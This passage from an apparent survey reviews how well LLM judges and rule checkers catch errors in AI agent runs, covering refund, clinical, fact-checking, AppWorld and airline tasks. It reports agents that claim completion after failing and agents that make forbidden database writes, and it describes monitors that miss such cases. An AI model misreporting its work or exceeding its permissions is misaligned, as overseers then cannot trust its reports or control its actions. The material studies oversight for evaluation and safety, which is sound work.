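| Requests the policy for an invented product code | unchanged | 34% | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | unchanged | 74% | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | unchanged | 76% | 0.00 | +1.00 |
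| Stops before refunding or escalating | holding message | 100% | +0.66 | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise | one sentence added | 50% | +0.16 | +0.18 |

The recall figures for the first four errors differ only because of where the program could plant them. The judge flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but only 10 of the 66 that ended in an escalation. The two errors with recall above 70% can occur only in runs that end in a refund. In October 2026, Mohammadi ran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model. Recall on these four errors fell to between 20% and 26%, and Δ stayed at zero.

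Separating the errors that broke the outcome from those that left it intact doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the errors that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation and 45% of those that didn't. These rates are only 39 and 5 percentage points higher than for the clean parents, so the 45% overstates how many subtle errors the judge detects. The increases come entirely from the two error types that change the reply.

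The step-checking judge flagged all 200 errors that the reply didn't show and none of the 100 clean runs. But it caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises (18%), although each was stated at the end of the text. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", and nothing in the record mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found that each followed the procedure and accepted the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A keyword search of its explanations for the 41 misses found that 39 discussed the reply and 11 mentioned the invented content. The 50 runs used only four different promises. The judge caught the one about an apology voucher all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs, so the 18% mostly reflects how often the voucher came up. Taking a majority of three samples didn't help, because most of the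 misses were the same in every sample.

Paired discrimination also exposes a judge that flags too much. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall of 99% and F1 score of 0.85 look good, but its Δ was −0.01. It named the correct step in 222 of its 297 correct flags, so it could often find the most suspicious step, but whether it flagged a run had almost nothing to do with whether the run contained an error.

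### What the judge sees and what it is asked

The reply-only and step-checking judges differed both in what they were shown and in their instructions. In October, Mohammadi therefore tested all four combinations of view and instructions, using the same model in one session and writing down predictions beforehand. The table gives Δ on the 200 errors that leave the reply unchanged.

| The judge reads | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
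|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

When the judge couldn't see the steps, neither instruction helped. (The −0.01 comes from one pair whose verdicts differed despite identical input.) When it could see them, it did fairly well even when told to report an error only if the reply itself gave it a reason to. It flagged all 100 refunds the agent issued without a check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 requests with an invented product code and 6 of the 50 redundant lookups. It flagged no clean runs under either instruction.

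So the judge's view determines whether it can detect these errors at all, and its instruction determines how many of the less serious ones it reports. Neither instruction solved the problem of invented promises. When the judge saw every step, its Δ on these was +0.26 when told to judge the reply and +0.18 when told to check each step. With 50 errors, that difference is too small to be conclusive.

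### Errors in clinical records

Ghafouri (2026) applied the same design to a higher-stakes setting in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*. The study used MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system in which agents look up laboratory results and place orders for de-identified patients. Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs, 137 from agents and 56 from scripts, and made 416 faulty copies with one error each. The eight error types were the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, a wrong unit, a decision that contradicts a laboratory result, a skipped laboratory check, a misreported value, an order the agent falsely claims to have placed, and a wrong medical code. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that judges were reacting to errors and not just to changes.

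Six open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters judged the runs. When they read only the task and the final answer and gave an overall verdict, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. The table shows average results when the judges were told to check each step.

| The judge reads | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
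| The above and the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The above and the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer could not tell faulty runs from correct ones, even when the error changed that answer. This result, in the first row, is worse than the argument about identical replies predicts. A wrong potassium level looks as plausible as the right one unless the judge can compare it with the laboratory result. Showing judges the system's responses raised Δ on misreported values by 0.64 and cut false alarms from 39% to 7%, so the missing evidence had lowered precision as well as recall.

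Including the agent's reasoning did not improve Δ overall, and it lowered Δ on misreported values by 0.18. The judges may have relied on the agent's account over the data, as the GPT-4o judge did on web tasks. Even when judges could see everything, misreported values were the hardest errors to catch, with a Δ of 0.45. Ghafouri reviewed 40 cases in which a judge had called a run safe, and in nine of them the judge had written in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record. Medical training did not guarantee better judging either, since MedGemma 27B missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses and the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B caught them all.

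Ghafouri also tested a rule-based checker that could consult the full patient record. On its own, it caught 71% of the planted errors, compared with 87% for a majority vote of the six judges. Together they caught 97%, because they tended to miss different errors. The checker caught all 38 skipped laboratory checks but none of the 60 wrong codes, all of which the judges' majority caught. On misreported values, the checker caught 70% and the majority only 35%. The benchmark's own grading program caught 91% of the errors but accepted every run with a skipped laboratory check.

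The 97% is the checker's recall, and the study's design doesn't allow a fair measure of its false-alarm rate. For the clean parents, Ghafouri kept only runs that the checker had already passed, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on them. Several of its rules also correspond closely to the planted error types, including the ones on patient identity, dosing and required laboratory checks. Ghafouri estimates that if 1% of runs contained errors, only a quarter of the best judge's flags would be correct and the rest would be false alarms.

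### Evidence lost before the judge reads it

A judge may not see every step even when the developer meant to show them all. A program called a renderer turns the agent's structured logs into text for the judge. When an agent calls a tool, its message text is often empty and the call is stored in a separate field. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a renderer that copied the messages and tool results but left out that field, so 53 of the 60 steps the judges were supposed to assess appeared blank.

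Neither the pipeline's safeguards nor the judges' answers revealed the problem. Each file matched its recorded hash, a digital fingerprint that shows only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded. Xia and colleagues gave five judges 30 steps where an agent had gone wrong and 30 earlier, correct steps from the same runs, each in two versions, one with the tool calls missing and one with them restored. The record ended at the step being judged. Each judge read every version twice, and the table includes a flag only if both verdicts were that the step was wrong.

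| Judge | Wrong steps flagged: calls missing | Wrong steps flagged: calls restored | Correct steps flagged: calls missing | Correct steps flagged: calls restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 20 | 23 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 | 19 | 17 | 7 |

Whenever a wrong step appeared blank, Opus 5 answered that it could not decide. The pipeline counted that answer as no flag, so the judge looked lenient when its input was missing. Luna flagged 20 of the 26 blank wrong steps and 22 of the 27 blank correct ones. Recall for Luna, Terra and Qwen was slightly lower with the calls restored, even though all three were better at telling wrong steps from correct ones. A developer who tracked only recall would have concluded that the repair made these judges worse.

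The omission also distorted the pipeline's test of whether a judge does better when it can read what happened after the step in question. With the calls missing, reading to the end of the run raised the number of wrong steps Opus 5 flagged from 2 to 17. With the calls restored, the number rose only from 20 to 22, so most of the apparent benefit of hindsight came from the missing calls.

These results come from one pipeline. Xia and colleagues chose it because they had already found the fault in it, so the results don't show how common such faults are. A developer can easily test for the fault by giving the renderer a message with no text and one tool call, then checking that the call's name, arguments and position appear in the output.

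Some pipelines also deliberately shorten what the judge reads. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), the judge received only the first 600 characters of each tool result, and the pipeline removed the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that compresses logs to a fixed number of characters but tries to keep the evidence of failure. A judge can also miss errors because it reads a conversation one turn at a time. *Catching One in Five* (2026) gives the example of an item that appears in a customer's shopping cart when the customer didn't ask for it. A judge can detect this error only if it can compare the current turn with earlier ones.

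Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, had seven models judge full runs from four benchmarks, then judge the same runs with some steps hidden. Of the verdicts that were correct on the full runs, 31% became wrong or unusable when a single summary action replaced several steps, 31% when a sub-agent's work was hidden, and 20% when a marker replaced the older part of the history. Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

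Missing evidence explains only part of this loss. The study starts from correct verdicts, so any random change counts as a loss. In a smaller test with two of the models, asking again with the same steps still hidden recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts, while restoring the exact record recovered 74% to 83%.

Judges failed differently depending on their instructions. When a summary action hid the steps, judges that gave a direct verdict lost 16% of their correct verdicts, nearly all of which became wrong. Judges that first had to cite visible evidence lost 35%, but in about two-thirds of those cases they gave no usable verdict instead of a wrong one. At a release gate, a missing verdict is less harmful than a wrong one, provided the developer treats it as a reason to look at the run.

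### How well planted errors stand in for natural ones

Planted errors come with exact labels, which avoids disagreements between human reviewers. The REFLECT benchmark uses them to test judges of research agents. But a judge's results on planted errors may not carry over to the errors that agents make on their own.

Software engineers evaluate their tests by making small artificial changes to a program, called mutants, and counting how many the tests detect. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, compared mutants with 357 real faults in five open-source programs. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more of the real faults, even after accounting for how much of the code the suites ran. In 2005, Andrews found that automatically generated mutants resembled real faults, while faults that people planted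 by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. By analogy, planted errors may be good enough for ranking judges, but a judge's recall on them is not an estimate of its recall on real errors.

The little direct evidence on agents supports that caution. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 refund requests with no planted errors. The rule checker and a check of the outcome found errors in 13 of these runs, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the October tests. The planted stops were more obvious, since they ended with a message saying the agent was looking into the matter. In the seven natural ones the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read like a resolution.

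The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13 but also flagged 18 of the 47 other runs, while the step-checking judge flagged 4 of those 47. The difference between a judge's flag rate on the 13 and its flag rate on the 47 was 0.46 for the reply-only judge and 0.38 for the step-checking judge, so the clear advantage of reading the steps didn't show up here. The sample is small, the same model did the work and judged it, and the checker couldn't detect redundant lookups or invented promises. Still, the agent made no errors that the checker could detect and that left the reply unchanged, which are the errors a judge needs to see the steps to catch.

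A detector can also fit the planted errors too closely. The original rule checker missed all 50 redundant lookups. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that required the script's exact sequence of calls, and it caught all 50 without flagging any clean run. On the agent's own runs, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 that the original checker had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated more than once.

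Other comparisons of planted and natural errors point in the same direction or are inconclusive:

- *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tested judges that review an agent's actions before it carries them out. On two sets of natural errors, judges caught 7 and 10 percentage points more when they reviewed three actions at a time instead of one. This matched the direction of the result on planted errors, but both confidence intervals included zero.
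- Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested cheap statistical monitors, which are not language models. They detected many planted failures but ranked natural ones no better than chance.
- *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found a substantial gap between how well judges graded synthetic mathematical reasoning and how well they graded the work of real students.

Planted errors also don't show how often agents make each mistake. In Ghafouri's study, the benchmark's grading program accepted 587 unmodified agent runs, and the record-based checker found a missing laboratory check in 9 of them (1.5%). That is far below the rates of hidden violations reported for customer service, although the rules and the ways of checking them differ.

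The tasks and models limit these results further. Each faulty run contains a single error, whereas in real runs one mistake often leads to others. The hospital system acknowledged orders without saving them, so the judges assessed proposed orders and not their consequences. Mohammadi used two small models, and Ghafouri's six judges were all open-weight. Any model would show zero discrimination on identical replies, because that result follows from the input alone. The perfect score for checking each step and the 18% recall on invented promises come from one 14-billion-parameter model, and a stronger judge might do much better on the promises.

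## Factual errors: judging without a way to look things up

A judge can read every step of a run and still accept a false statement in the answer. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) asked Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, which North African country has a plain green flag. It answered Chad. The judge, Qwen3 14B, accepted this answer, saying that Chad's flag "is indeed a single solid green rectangle". The flag has blue, yellow and red stripes. If the answering model had looked the flag up, the page would have been in its trajectory and the judge could have checked the answer against it. Without such a page, a judge can rely only on what it learned in training and how plausible the claim sounds.

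Subtle errors are hard to detect by plausibility, because a model that gets a fact wrong usually still names something of the right kind. The judge may also get the same fact wrong.

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, call this the closed-world limit. They write an ordinary judge as a function

ŷ = J(x, C),

where x is the work under review, C is the context supplied with it, such as a rubric or a reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict. Evidence can be missing from x and C in two ways. The judge may not have seen an event: an agent reports that it saved a file, and the record doesn't show what is on the disk. Or the judge may not know a fact, such as whether a dosage matches current prescribing information.

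A judge needs a source to check a fact it doesn't know, but it needs to inspect the files, database or screen to check an event it didn't see. No model can detect an event that left no trace in the record, whereas recall on factual errors varies with the model and the question because some models know more than others. Missing knowledge also causes false alarms. You et al. point out that a judge working from its own assumptions may penalise a valid approach that it doesn't know.

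### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a judge can grade answers to questions it gets wrong itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. Another 40 maths and reasoning questions came from MT-Bench, the chatbot benchmark of Zheng and colleagues. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each response with the reference answer at hand. Dropping the 14% of responses without a clear majority left 1,036. Five of the six models then served as judges.

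The judges agreed well with the experts mainly on questions the judges had answered correctly. In one test, GPT-4o had to pick the correct response from a pair, using its own answer to the question as the reference. On questions it had answered incorrectly, its kappa with the experts was only 0.16, little better than chance. Asking a judge to answer the question first therefore doesn't make its judgments reliable when that answer is wrong.

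Reference answers written by the experts recovered much of the lost agreement. With them, the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o did without them. The next table shows how Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly.

| Reference given to the judge | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified as correct | 0.61 |
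| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Written by an expert, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

Kappa doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms, and these models date from 2024. Newer tests on other questions had similar results. Badshah and colleagues had four small judges grade answers to questions from four public question sets. From memory, the judges were right 44% to 78% of the time, depending on the judge, the questions and the model that answered. With three web search results, they were right 68% to 88% of the time. The lowest figure, 44%, is worse than a coin toss. It came from Qwen3 8B grading its own answers to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. With search results, Qwen3 8B was right 88% of the time on this task.

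### Comparing an answer with a reference

A judge with a reference only has to decide whether the response agrees with it, so the judge doesn't need to know the answer. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured the difference this makes by giving the same claims to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B with and without a trusted reference. They took 300 true claims from FEVER, a collection of short statements paired with evidence from Wikipedia, and changed a number in each, then did the same with names. They also used 190 false claims from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims paired with research abstracts.

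| Kind of false claim | Claims | All three judges accept, no reference | All three accept, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 214 | 34 (15.9%) | 0 |
| Changed name | 286 | 9 (3.1%) | 0 |
| Contradicted by a scientific abstract | 190 | 10 (5.3%) | 0 |

The first two rows cover only the altered claims that GPT-4o recognised as false without help, so a better-informed model could have caught them. Across all altered claims, the unanimous panel misjudged 20% of the changed numbers.

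The three judges often missed the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that all three accept a false claim would be the product of their individual miss rates. The observed rate was 3 times that product for wrong numbers and 18 times for wrong names.

Without references, these panels flagged many true claims, so they don't fit the pattern of a precise judge with low recall. By majority, the panel flagged 57% of the claims with changed numbers and 42% of the true ones. For names, it flagged 88% of the changed claims and 36% of the true ones. With references, the majority flagged every altered claim and no true ones.

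Larger models raised fewer false alarms but missed about as many errors. Zhou and Lin gave the scientific claims to a panel of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B. A majority of this panel accepted 44 of the 190 false claims, compared with 40 for the small panel, and the number accepted unanimously rose from 10 to 21. The published counts imply that the larger panel's majority accepted 73% of the true claims, up from 60%.

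The perfect scores on FEVER are a best case, because each false claim differed from its source by a single detail. Comparing longer answers takes more judgment. Even with a reference for the facts, a judge must decide how much detail an answer needs. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers. It caught 97% of the answers that human raters considered incorrect, but it also flagged 15% of those they considered correct, some because they were less specific than the official answer, though consistent with it. In the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, by contrast, judges with a reference accepted most under-specified answers.

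Giving a judge reference material also doesn't ensure that it catches every error in a long answer. *VADE* (2026) describes a judge of financial and legal analyses that reads a reference analysis, the evidence and a list of items to score. The judge agreed with expert reviewers on 96.7% of 632 items. But an answer passes only if every item passes, and the reviewers rejected 6 of the 30 answers that the judge had passed.

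### When the reference is wrong or misses the point

Giving a judge a wrong reference answer is worse than giving it none. In the table from *No Free Labels*, wrong references lowered kappa from 0.46 to 0.21, because a judge that follows them rejects correct answers. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

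Reference answers also go out of date. The expected answer to the flag question was Libya, which gave up its plain green flag in 2011. A judge using that reference would reject the correct answer that no North African country has such a flag today.

A reference can even distract a judge from an error it would otherwise notice. Zhou and Lin wrote 300 self-contradictory claims, which a judge can reject without a source. The majority of the small panel accepted 4 of them without references and 42 with references. The judges were prompted to decide whether the claim was consistent with the reference, and they seem to have checked little else.

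### Searching for evidence

Most agent tasks have no reference answer, so the judge has to find evidence itself. The usual procedure comes from research on the accuracy of long generated texts. In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a text into short statements and reports the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. In 2024, Wei and colleagues replaced the fixed source with web search in SAFE, where a language model issues queries for each statement and reads the results. The steps are these:

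1. Extract the factual claims from the answer, rewriting each so that it makes sense on its own.
2. Search for sources that bear on each claim.
3. Label the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable.
4. Combine the labels into a verdict on the answer.

Later systems mostly change the second step. SAGE, published by Badshah and colleagues in 2026, searches repeatedly and combines what it finds before judging an answer. After each search, FIRE either gives a verdict or searches again.

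The "unverifiable" label can matter more than "correct" or "incorrect". Masoero (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, evaluated an Amazon support agent by extracting 1,121 claims from 192 of its replies. Three judges compared each claim with what a human engineer had written on the same ticket. By majority, they labelled 245 claims correct, 57 incorrect and 813 unverifiable, and they split three ways on the other 6. Most claims were unverifiable because the engineers' replies were short. The agent's accuracy is 81% if unverifiable claims are excluded and 22% if they all count as errors. A pipeline that accepts unverifiable claims will also accept any errors among them, while one that flags them all will raise so many false alarms that the real errors are hard to find. Even the 81% is uncertain, since a human who checked 51 of the labels agreed with the panel only modestly, with a kappa of about 0.30.

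Poor search results have a similar effect. Zhou and Lin let the small panel recheck each scientific claim it had accepted, using a basic keyword search in place of trusted references. The search found relevant evidence for fewer than half of the false claims. After rechecking, the panel accepted about 2% of false claims, down from 21%, but it also accepted only about 30% of true claims, down from 60%. Part of the gain in recall came from judges rejecting any claim the passages didn't confirm.

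Web searches also return unreliable and irrelevant pages. For the flag question, the three results were a Wikipedia passage on Libya's former flag, a Facebook post about the flags of Ireland and Ivory Coast, and a Reddit comment on the colour green in Islam. The judge correctly used the Wikipedia passage, but this was an easy case. Tests on well-known false claims can overstate a search-based judge's accuracy, because the judge may find an article that has already debunked the claim.

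### Declining to judge

A judge can also decline to give a verdict when it lacks evidence. The system in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* combines this with search, in two modes:

1. The judge gives a verdict from memory. Its uncertainty is the entropy −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p), where p is the probability it assigns to "true". If this is at or below a threshold t₁, the verdict stands.
2. Otherwise the system searches the web with the original question, and the judge reads the top three results and decides again. If its uncertainty is now at or below a second threshold t₂, the new verdict stands.
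3. If not, the judge abstains and the case goes to a person.

The developer chooses a maximum error rate α and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. If R is the true share of wrong verdicts among those the judge delivers, the aim is

Pr(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

To choose the thresholds, the developer runs the system on cases with known labels. For each pair of thresholds, the developer uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard formula for binomial data, to calculate an upper limit on R from the number of wrong verdicts. The developer then picks the pair that delivers the most verdicts while keeping this limit at or below α. With δ at 0.05, certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes at least 59 delivered verdicts, even if none of them are wrong.

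The guarantee requires future cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, with the same judge and answering model. It also assumes that searches keep returning evidence of similar quality. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches after about three months, fewer than half of the pages were the same, but error rates stayed below the target. The labels must also be correct. In the main experiments, another language model supplied them by comparing answers with references.

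The guarantee holds only for thresholds fixed in advance. The main experiments picked the pair that performed best on the calibration data, so its performance there was likely due partly to chance. Badshah and colleagues also report results with a conservative correction for this. The table shows the share of cases in which Qwen3 8B gave a verdict when grading its own answers with α set to 20%.

| Question set | Memory only | With search | With search, corrected |
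|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA (needs several facts) | 5% | 74% | 30% |

The gains from search are large, but the retrieved evidence accounts for only part of them. As a control, the study ran the search prompt with the results left blank. On HotpotQA, the judge still delivered verdicts in 57% of cases, compared with 5% from memory and 74% with real results. Most of the improvement on that set therefore came from changing the prompt. The 20% error target is also loose. With a 5% target, the uncorrected system delivered verdicts for 12% of the TriviaQA cases and almost none of the others.

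The guarantee does not cover recall, because R, like accuracy, counts missed errors and false alarms together. If 10% of answers are wrong, a judge that confidently accepts every answer meets a target of 15% with a recall of zero.

Searching only when the judge is unsure also misses its confident mistakes. Zhou and Lin compared two ways of deciding which claims to check against a reference. When they checked only the claims the judges disagreed on, 20% of the changed numbers were still accepted. Checking every claim the majority accepted reduced this to zero, with about half as many calls to the judges as checking everything. But this method doesn't recheck true claims that the panel has rejected, so the false-alarm rate stayed at 42%.

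When search fails to correct a wrong verdict, Badshah and colleagues distinguish four kinds of remaining error:

- An ambiguous question leads the search to the wrong topic.
- The results are relevant but lack the fact that would settle the matter.
- The results contain the fact, but the judge still gets the verdict wrong, for example by rejecting an answer because its wording doesn't match exactly.
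- The judge is right and the label is wrong, because the comparison with the reference failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

Better retrieval can help only with the first two.

### Missing evidence and misread evidence

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each stage goes wrong. The system checked 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims that fact-checkers had investigated. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model read up to eight passages per claim and labelled the claim supported, refuted, lacking enough information or, for AVeriTeC, subject to conflicting evidence. In one condition, the system searched small collections containing only evidence that human annotators had selected. In the other, it searched all of Wikipedia or a large archive of web pages. The table shows which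 stage the evidence had reached when the system made a mistake, excluding claims for which no evidence existed.

| Where the problem arose | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence absent from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Search didn't find it | 0 | 28 |
| System found it but didn't show it to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Judge had all the evidence, final verdict wrong | 56 | 20 |
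| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the small collections, nearly all mistakes happened after the evidence had reached the judge. Retrieval was the larger problem with the full collections, although the two columns aren't strictly comparable. For web claims in the full collections, the evidence counted as complete if the judge saw any passage from each page the annotators had cited, even the wrong passage.

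Many of the mistakes on the small collections were needless abstentions. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as clearly true or false, and it had all the evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself abstained on 15 of the 33. For instance, it did not conclude that a film described as science fiction was not a horror film. On the other 18, the judge reached a decision and an automatic rule overturned it. One rule triggered an extra review whenever a claim seemed to report what someone had said, and it mistook the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" for a verb of speech.

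Several stages contributed to the wrong answer on a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence that contradicts the claim. The judge concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage backed this verdict, a rule changed it to "not enough information". An accuracy score would show only that the answer was wrong, and a developer might respond by improving the search, even though it had found the right evidence.

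Moving from the small to the full collections lowered accuracy by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the dataset. On AVeriTeC, the system labelled 42 of the 66 false claims refuted with the small collection, but only 20 with the full one. On the two Wikipedia sets, almost all of the drop came from claims that the annotators had marked as lacking enough evidence. The system labelled 49 of these 65 claims correctly with the small collections but only 14 with all of Wikipedia, where it found related pages and usually gave a definite verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether some of those verdicts were justified.

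More searching didn't recover the loss. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, an agent that chose its own searches made almost nine model calls per claim, compared with about one for a single search. Of the 488 claims that had any evidence, the agent gave the judge complete evidence for 233, compared with 309 for the single search. Accuracy was 54.2% with the agent and 55.7% with the single search, a difference within the margin of error. Both used the same 9-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might search better. The kind of claim may also matter, since an earlier study by Tian and colleagues found that a web-search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER.

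## Comparing what the agent claims with what it changed

Looking up facts can't show whether an agent did what it says it did, and the agent's own report of success is weak evidence. An edit can appear on the screen without being saved to disk, an operation can fail without a warning, and an agent can make a forbidden change and end the conversation as if nothing were wrong.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* measured how often failing agents claim success on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps whose database records show what each agent changed. Among agents that explicitly signal when they are done, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of completion. Agents read data, changed nothing and reported that they had finished. False claims were more common on easy tasks. The LLM judges treated longer, more complex sequences of actions as a sign of success.

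### Credit for work that never happened

A judge can miss even an execution failure if the text around it reads like progress. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 42 models as agents on 233 tasks, for a total of 9,218 runs. A judge built on Qwen3.5-VL-Plus scored 4,096 of the runs, sometimes together with a program. It read the task, a summary of the trajectory, the files the agent left and a rubric. In early tests, it gave points to empty outputs and to runs that never produced the required file.

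Liu and colleagues therefore audited its positive scores. A program picked out 182 runs with weak signs of execution, based on how much the agent wrote, whether it called a tool or wrote a file, and how many tokens it used. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the full trajectory of each run and found that the evidence did not support the score in 143 of them.

| Pattern | What happened | Runs |
|---|---|---|
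| Deadlock loop | The agent repeated equivalent steps until it ran out of room for more text | 86 |
| Rubric leakage | The judge credited the agent with the reference answer printed in the rubric | 26 |
| Pseudo-tool call | The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call, and nothing ran | 20 |
| Output instability | The output was incomplete or malformed | 7 |
| Timeout with credit | The agent ran out of time and still received points | 4 |

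In one task, the agent had to identify the disease that killed the author of a pictured book and save the answer in a text file. It named the right disease in text that resembled a write command, but no file existed. The judge still gave full marks. In another run, an agent had to find anomalies in a table and answered that there were none. The rubric listed two, and the judge praised the agent for finding both.

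The 86 loops are surprising, since GPT-4o found 97% of the looping web runs when asked about loops directly. Here the judge had only a summary of each run and was scoring a rubric, which may explain the difference. All 86 came from open-weight models running on a single graphics card with a short context limit. These models account for 124 of the 143 cases, so the mix of patterns would probably differ for stronger agents.

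The 143 cases are 3.5% of the scores that involved the judge. The judge's miss rate can't be calculated because Liu and colleagues don't report how many failed executions it scored correctly. The audit also skipped wrong answers from runs that looked active. Human experts scored 100 runs from the same pool. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.098 on average before the audit and by 0.049 after it.

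### Forbidden changes at an airline desk

At a customer's request, an airline's agent cancels a reservation that the airline's policy doesn't allow it to cancel. The conversation ends politely, and the judge passes the run. This case comes from *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a November 2026 study of airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench. Two agents attempted 90 tasks repeatedly under four settings, for 2,160 episodes in total. A GPT-4.1 mini judge read each episode twice. The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the agent's actions with the expected ones.

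The judge gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the state-based scoring in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the scoring failed, so its error recall by that standard was 8%. It flagged only 17 of the 1,153 episodes that the scoring passed.

State-based scoring makes mistakes too, so two people labelled 120 of the episodes. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy and made the right decision about changing data. Weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes, their labels imply that the agent mishandled about 43% of requests. The judge caught about 8% of those, and state-based scoring about 84%.

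In 11 of the 120 labelled episodes, the agent made a forbidden write, meaning it changed the database when it should have left it alone. The judge passed all 11. The judge had received shortened input, so the study repeated the test with full transcripts and added stronger models, each with and without the policy document. It also tested a simple rule that compares whether the task calls for a write with whether one happened.

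| Evaluator | Forbidden writes caught, of 11 | Wrong decisions about writing caught, of 53 | Fully correct episodes flagged, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |
| Write rule | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| State-based scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 |

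Eleven cases are too few to measure recall precisely. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 5 of them without the policy, which is consistent with a true recall anywhere from 17% to 77%. The range could be wider still, because several episodes can come from the same task and so may not be independent. The 11 cases also come from the 120 labelled episodes, not all 2,160. Separately, the study reports forbidden writes in 11.1% of the episodes that ran without safeguards (60 of 540), using the write rule alone. All but two of those 60 were airline tasks.

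The rule's perfect score is almost guaranteed by definition. The study counted a write as forbidden if the annotators judged the decision about writing to be wrong and the benchmark expected no write. The rule flags every unexpected write, so it could not have missed a forbidden one. A fairer test is the 53 episodes in which the annotators judged the decision about writing to be wrong. The rule caught 24 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol caught 34, but the rule raised far fewer false alarms. In 25 of the 29 episodes the rule missed, the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

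Giving GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini the policy didn't help them. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden write but also flagged nearly three-quarters of the fully correct episodes.

The study also tested checking each change before the agent makes it. A second model read a digest of the conversation and could object to a proposed write. Under the strictest setting, repeated objections blocked the write. These checks didn't significantly reduce forbidden writes. In one retail episode, the checking model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could find no confirmation that the order was still pending. The order system had returned that status, but the digest kept only the first 800 characters of each message and the status began at character 950. The agent never made the change, and the judge passed this episode too.

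### Inspecting the machine

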